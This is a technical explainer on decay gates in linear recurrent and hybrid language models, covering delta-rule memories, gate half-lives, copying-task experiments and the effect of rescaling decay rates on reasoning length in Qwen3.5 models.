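Gated recurrence is back in wide use in large language models, in a form that trains much faster than an LSTM. In a linear recurrent model, the new memory is a linear function of the old one, so a processor can work through many tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel during training. Tumma, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *LinQuant*, tested three production models of this kind. Nemotron-H uses a recurrent layer called Mamba-2, Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention. All three are hybrids that also contain some attention layers, which compare the current token directly with every earlier one. The forget gates in their recurrent layers are usually called decay gates.

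### A memory of keys and values

An LSTM unit stores a single number, whereas a linear recurrent layer stores several matrices, one for each of its heads. For every token, a head computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ from the layer's input. In plain linear attention, it then updates its memory $S_t$ and reads from it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The product $v_t k_t^\top$ stores the value under the key. If all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored under it. In practice keys overlap, so a query also returns parts of other values. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes this interference as the central failure of the simple form, because it grows as more pairs are added to a memory of fixed size.

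A decay gate reduces the interference by fading old content:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top$$

The vector $\alpha_t$ contains one number between 0 and 1 for each column, or channel, of the memory. A head with a single decay gate uses the same number for all its channels.

The delta rule removes only what the new value should replace:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

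Here $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the memory currently returns for the key $k_t$, and the head writes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference between the new value and this one. If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the new value replaces the old one under that key, and values stored under perpendicular keys don't change.

| Layer | Decay gates | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | No |
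| DeltaNet | None | Yes |
| Mamba-2 | One per head | No |
| Gated linear attention | One per channel | No |
| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | Yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per channel | Yes |

In the last two layers, the decay gate acts on the memory before the delta rule does, so their heads can forget in two ways. Even a head whose decay gate stays at 1 loses a stored value when it writes a new one under a similar key. Mia and Amini (2026) point out in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* that the product of the decay gates is therefore only an upper limit on how much of a stored value survives.

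In Mamba-2, as in the original Mamba, the step size affects both how much of the old state is forgotten and how strongly the new input is written, whereas Gated DeltaNet computes its decay gate and its write strength $\beta_t$ separately.

### Gates that don't depend on the memory

An LSTM's gates depend on the hidden state, which comes from the memory they control. The decay gates in the table depend only on the layer's input at the current token. As Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SDG*, the same token representation therefore always produces the same gate, whatever the layer has stored. This allows a processor to compute the gates for a whole stretch of text before updating the memory.

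In a linear recurrent model, a decay gate's value depends only on the layer's input vector and a fixed set of weights, so its cause is easier to trace than in an LSTM. The gate can still respond to earlier text, because the input carries context from the layers below. But a unit cannot help set the gates of other units in its own layer, as unit 1150 did for the number units in the LSTM language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied. That control signal would have to come from a lower layer.

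Linear updates also limit what a layer can compute. Suppose a network has to track whether it has read an odd or an even number of 1s. It could flip the sign of a stored number at each 1, but a decay gate between 0 and 1 can only shrink the number. The delta rule can't flip the sign either if $\beta_t$ stays below 1, because it multiplies the content stored under the key by $1-\beta_t$. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Grazzi and colleagues that recurrences limited to positive factors, as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet typically are, can't solve this task. Allowing negative factors removes this obstacle.

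Mishra and colleagues' own network, M²RNN, has a matrix memory, like linear attention, but applies a non-linear function at every step, like an LSTM. Its forget gate still depends only on the input. The network learned to track repeated rearrangements of three objects perfectly, even in sequences longer than those in training. A network can therefore do this kind of tracking with a gate that doesn't depend on the memory, provided that the rest of the update is non-linear.

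Deng and colleagues tested how much access to the memory improves a gate. Every 64 tokens, their layer calculates how much its memory has changed and uses the change to set an extra decay for each entry. In a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights, average accuracy on three tests of finding an item in a long text rose from 49.6% to 55.7%. A control version computed the extra decay from what the last 64 tokens would have written into an empty memory and reached 55.0%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on access to the stored contents. The remaining 0.7 points are weak evidence that this access helps, because each version has only one score.

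### A sigmoid raised to a power

Decay gates in these models are often sigmoids raised to a power $p$:

$$\alpha = \sigma(a)^p$$

*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) introduces KronLSTM, a relative of the LSTM in which each head learns its own power. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet use the same function in a different notation. Mia and Amini write their gate as $\exp(-\lambda\,\mathrm{softplus}(x))$, where $\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$ and each head learns a rate $\lambda$. This equals $(1+e^x)^{-\lambda} = \sigma(-x)^\lambda$, so the rate is the power and the pre-activation has the opposite sign.

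Raising a gate to the power $p$ multiplies its half-life by $1/p$. The table compares a plain sigmoid with one raised to the power 1/16.

| Pre-activation | Plain sigmoid | Half-life (steps) | Power of 1/16 | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.876 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.958 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 5.5 | 0.992 | 87 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 38 | 0.9989 | 611 |

A pre-activation of 0 now gives a gate of 0.958. Hartl and colleagues say the design is meant to let heads work at very different time scales without large pre-activations.

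The power mostly changes a gate's initial value. Near 1, both functions have a slope of approximately $1-\alpha$, or about 0.001 at a gate value of 0.999, and they have the same order of saturation by Ohno and colleagues' definition. But a network that starts with a half-life of 16 steps passes a much stronger error signal across long distances than one that starts with a half-life of 1. In the one-dimensional memory problem, a weak error signal was a larger obstacle than the small slope.

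The usual saturation thresholds are almost useless for such gates. With a power of 1/16, a gate exceeds 0.9 whenever its pre-activation is above about −1.5. If pre-activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 93% of the gates count as right-saturated before training, compared with about 3% of plain sigmoid gates that are saturated at one end or the other. A left-saturated gate would need a pre-activation below about −37.

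*SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a language model that learns one constant decay value per head. Across four training runs, the values in its first block all lay between 0.906 and 0.922. These all count as right-saturated, yet their half-lives are only 7.1 to 8.5 tokens. Even in the later blocks, half-lives reach only about 15 tokens.

For decay gates, then, a histogram of half-lives is much more informative than a histogram of gate values.

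### Channels that keep everything or nothing

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured half-lives in networks trained to copy. Each network had a single recurrent layer with eight heads, each with a memory of 128 by 128 numbers. The network read up to 4,096 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, followed by a marker, and then had to reproduce them in order. At each position of the copy it received the correct previous tokens, so one mistake didn't cause others. Lindqvist and Orvieto switched off all writing, erasing and decay during the copying stage, so the decay gates could affect the memory only while the network was reading.

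They calculated each channel's half-life from the geometric mean of its gate values. They also reran each trained network with all its decay gates fixed at 1 and everything else unchanged. The table gives the results for sequences of 4,096 tokens.

| Layer | Decay gates | Channels with a half-life below 1 token | Accuracy with learned gates | Accuracy with gates fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
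| Linear attention | None | – | 91.4% | – |
| DeltaNet | None | – | 90.4% | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | 0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention | One per head | 0% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention | One per channel | 30.7% | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per channel | 43.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |

The per-channel gates split into two groups, with fewer than 0.4% of channels in between. In the fast group, the median share of memory that survived one step was about 0.000007 in gated linear attention and 0.00000001 in Kimi Delta Attention. Channels in the other group kept at least 95.8% of their contents over all 4,096 steps, which corresponds to a gate of about 0.99999.

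These are by far the sharpest gates in any of the networks discussed so far, but each channel effectively has a fixed role, so the gates don't work as switches. A channel that keeps 95.8% of its contents over the whole sequence can't have closed at any point, while a channel in the fast group keeps almost nothing from one token to the next.

The per-head gates stayed extremely close to 1. Their half-lives were above a billion tokens in Gated DeltaNet and around 200,000 tokens in gated linear attention with one gate per head, where one head was an exception at near 10,000.

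Forgetting anything while reading does not help a network copy random tokens, so the fast channels are a failure of training, which is how Lindqvist and Orvieto interpret them. They occurred in every head and left about 89 of the 128 channels usable in gated linear attention and 72 in Kimi Delta Attention. If accuracy fell in proportion to the lost channels, it would drop from the 91.4% measured without decay gates to about 63% in gated linear attention, and from 90.4% to about 51% in Kimi Delta Attention. The accuracies measured with decay gates, 66.8% and 48.5%, are close to these values, so the lost channels could account for most of the deficit.

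It is less clear why so many channels ended up near 0. One possibility is that a channel that erases its contents at every token gets almost no error signal from distant tokens, so it can't learn to keep its contents. A per-head gate combines the training signals of 128 channels, so it may be less likely to get stuck near 0 in this way. Recording the gates during training would help test this explanation.

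The results also show that better recall of recent tokens is not reliable evidence of decay. Kimi Delta Attention copied the last eighth of the sequence better than the first (52.3% against 44.9%), but DeltaNet, which has no decay gates, had a similar gap (92.9% against 87.6%). Gated linear attention with per-channel gates did almost equally well at both ends. The preference for recent tokens therefore seems to come from the delta rule, whose later writes partly overwrite earlier ones.

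### What fixing the gates at 1 adds

A histogram of Kimi Delta Attention's gates would have two clean peaks, much like the distribution that Li and colleagues wanted for the LSTM's gates, but it would not show whether the network's output depends on the gate values. The intervention tests this directly, and its results are quite different for the three designs.

In Gated DeltaNet, replacing the learned gates with 1 left accuracy unchanged to three decimal places, so the network did not need its decay gates on this task, and the small differences between their values did not matter. In Kimi Delta Attention, the same change reduced accuracy to 0.4%, or about 16 correct tokens out of 4,096. This trained network depended on its gates near 0, although a DeltaNet without decay gates solves the task far better.

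These two facts are compatible because the other weights had adapted to the gates. With its decay fixed at 1, a channel that had always been nearly empty accumulates thousands of writes, which the network has not learned to handle. The damage may be worse under the delta rule because each new write depends on what the memory currently returns, so unwanted content corrupts later writes as well as reads. Gated linear attention has only the second problem, which would fit its much smaller drop, from 66.8% to 58.4%, but that network also had fewer fast channels.

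On the copying task, tests of what a trained Kimi Delta Attention network relies on give the opposite result from tests of what the task requires.

The evidence comes from one training run per design, with a single layer and one synthetic task, so another random start might produce a different share of fast channels. The handicap also depends on network size. In smaller networks on the same kind of task, every design copied at most about 6% fewer tokens than plain linear attention. The ranking doesn't hold for language either. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained 20-layer language models with about 340 million weights, and Kimi Delta Attention came closest to standard attention at predicting rare word pairs that had already occurred in the text.

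Poor recall in a language model does not show that decay gates are the cause. A DeltaNet language model without decay gates predicted 56% of tokens correctly when it had to copy a passage of 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it did hardly better than it would have without seeing the passage. After further training on copying, it reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, with the same memory size and still no decay gates.

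### Half-lives in pretrained models

In ordinary text, some information is worth keeping and some is worth forgetting, so a network's decay gates could look quite different. The largest measurements come from *FlashQLA* by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who wanted to save computation by ignoring text that a head had already forgotten. They examined two hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers, Qwen3.8-27B and the much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, on sequences of 32,000 tokens. For each head, they measured the decay window, the number of tokens after which the product of the decay gates falls below $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.

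The window was shorter than 8,000 tokens for 66.9% of heads in the smaller model and 80.7% in the larger one. At a constant decay rate, a window of 8,000 tokens corresponds to a gate of about 0.9988 and a half-life of about 550 tokens. Most heads therefore lose half of a stored value within roughly a page of text. The rest keep it for longer, some well beyond the length of the test sequences.

Gated DeltaNet's billion-token half-lives on the copying task are evidently not typical of the design, because the heads in these language models have a wide range of much shorter time scales.

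Lin and colleagues also estimated each head's window from its median gate value on 24 inputs. Each head had a characteristic window that persisted across inputs, but the exact length varied, so their software recalculates it for each text. A head's time scale is therefore fairly stable, like the time constants of LSTM units, but it adjusts somewhat to the text.

Gates with the same decay window can spread their forgetting differently over the tokens. A gate that stays at 0.99 forgets gradually, while one that stays at 1 but drops to 0.37 at every hundredth token works almost as a switch, yet both have windows of about 1,000 tokens. Their medians are 0.99 and 1, so comparing each head's window based on the median with its window based on the full product would help to distinguish gradual forgetting from occasional resets.

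The time scales in a smaller model look more like two groups. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), six heads had time constants of 1 to 3 tokens, and nine had time constants of 5 to 322 tokens. The paper calls these half-lives, but they are times to decay to $1/e$. If the decay rates were constant, the fast heads would have gates between about 0.37 and 0.72, and the slow ones between 0.82 and 0.997. The fast heads are therefore soft on average, unlike the channels that erased everything in the copying networks. The gap between 3 and 5 tokens is small compared with the range within the slow group, so the heads could equally well form one broad spread.

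The length of the training texts may also influence these time scales. Mia and Amini cite work by Chen and colleagues on Mamba models that fail on texts longer than those in training. Chen and colleagues traced the failure to an inability to forget, which arises when the training texts are too short to fill the memory and the model never has to learn when to clear it.

### Changing the rate of forgetting in a reasoning model

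Mia and Amini tested whether the learned rates matter in pretrained models. In three Qwen3.5 hybrids, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, they multiplied the rate $\lambda$ of every recurrent head by the same factor $\kappa$. This raises each decay gate to the power $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 2$, a gate of 0.99 becomes 0.98 and its half-life falls from 69 tokens to 34. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the half-life doubles. They changed no other weights and did no further training.

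Squaring the gates also tests whether they are effectively binary, because squaring leaves only 0 and 1 unchanged. In the Gated DeltaNet that had learned to copy, it would shorten half-lives of over a billion tokens to over half a billion, which would make no difference. In the Qwen3.5 models, it changed the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed 179-token text by 0.15 to 0.19 on average, so a typical token became more or less likely by a factor of about 1.2. Some heads must therefore lose a noticeable part of their memory even over such short distances.

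The edit also changed how long the models reasoned before answering math problems. The table gives results for 200 problems, with a limit of 34,000 tokens per response.

| Model | Change in reasoning length, $\kappa = 0.5$ | Change in reasoning length, $\kappa = 2$ | Accuracy with $\kappa$ at 0.5, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | +31.7% | −13.7% | 25.0%, 66.5%, 76.0% |
| 4 billion weights | +55.4% | −12.2% | 81.5%, 95.0%, 95.5% |
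| 9 billion weights | +48.5% | −22.6% | 83.5%, 96.0%, 97.0% |

Faster forgetting shortened the reasoning and slower forgetting lengthened it. On 500 further problems not used to choose the factor, $\kappa = 2$ shortened the reasoning by 11.7% to 18.6%, with no detected loss of accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy rose mainly because more of its responses finished within the limit. On the problems in the table, its accuracy on finished responses fell from 97.8% to 95.0%.

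The two directions have opposite effects, which suggests that the effects come from the rate of forgetting and not just from general damage to the network. Mia and Amini note that an edit of the same size with random signs would test this directly. They don't know why faster forgetting shortens the reasoning. The edit changes all the recurrent heads at once, so it can't show which heads are responsible or what they store.

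These results make it unlikely that the decay gates in Qwen3.5 are mostly binary, or that their exact levels are irrelevant. The same may not be true of Kimi Linear, because it uses per-channel gates, the kind that split into two extreme groups on the copying task. Measuring each channel's half-life in Kimi Linear, and then fixing the fastest channels at 1, would show whether the split also occurs in a model trained on language.

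In a hybrid model, even a correctly measured half-life applies only to the recurrent memory. One in four layers in Qwen3.5 is an attention layer, which can still access the whole text after a recurrent head's memory of it has decayed. Mia and Amini cite an analysis by Afendulev and colleagues in which hybrids used their attention layers for exact retrieval from the text, while the recurrent memory shaped properties such as the language of the output. A decay gate near 0 can therefore clear a head's memory while the information remains available through attention.
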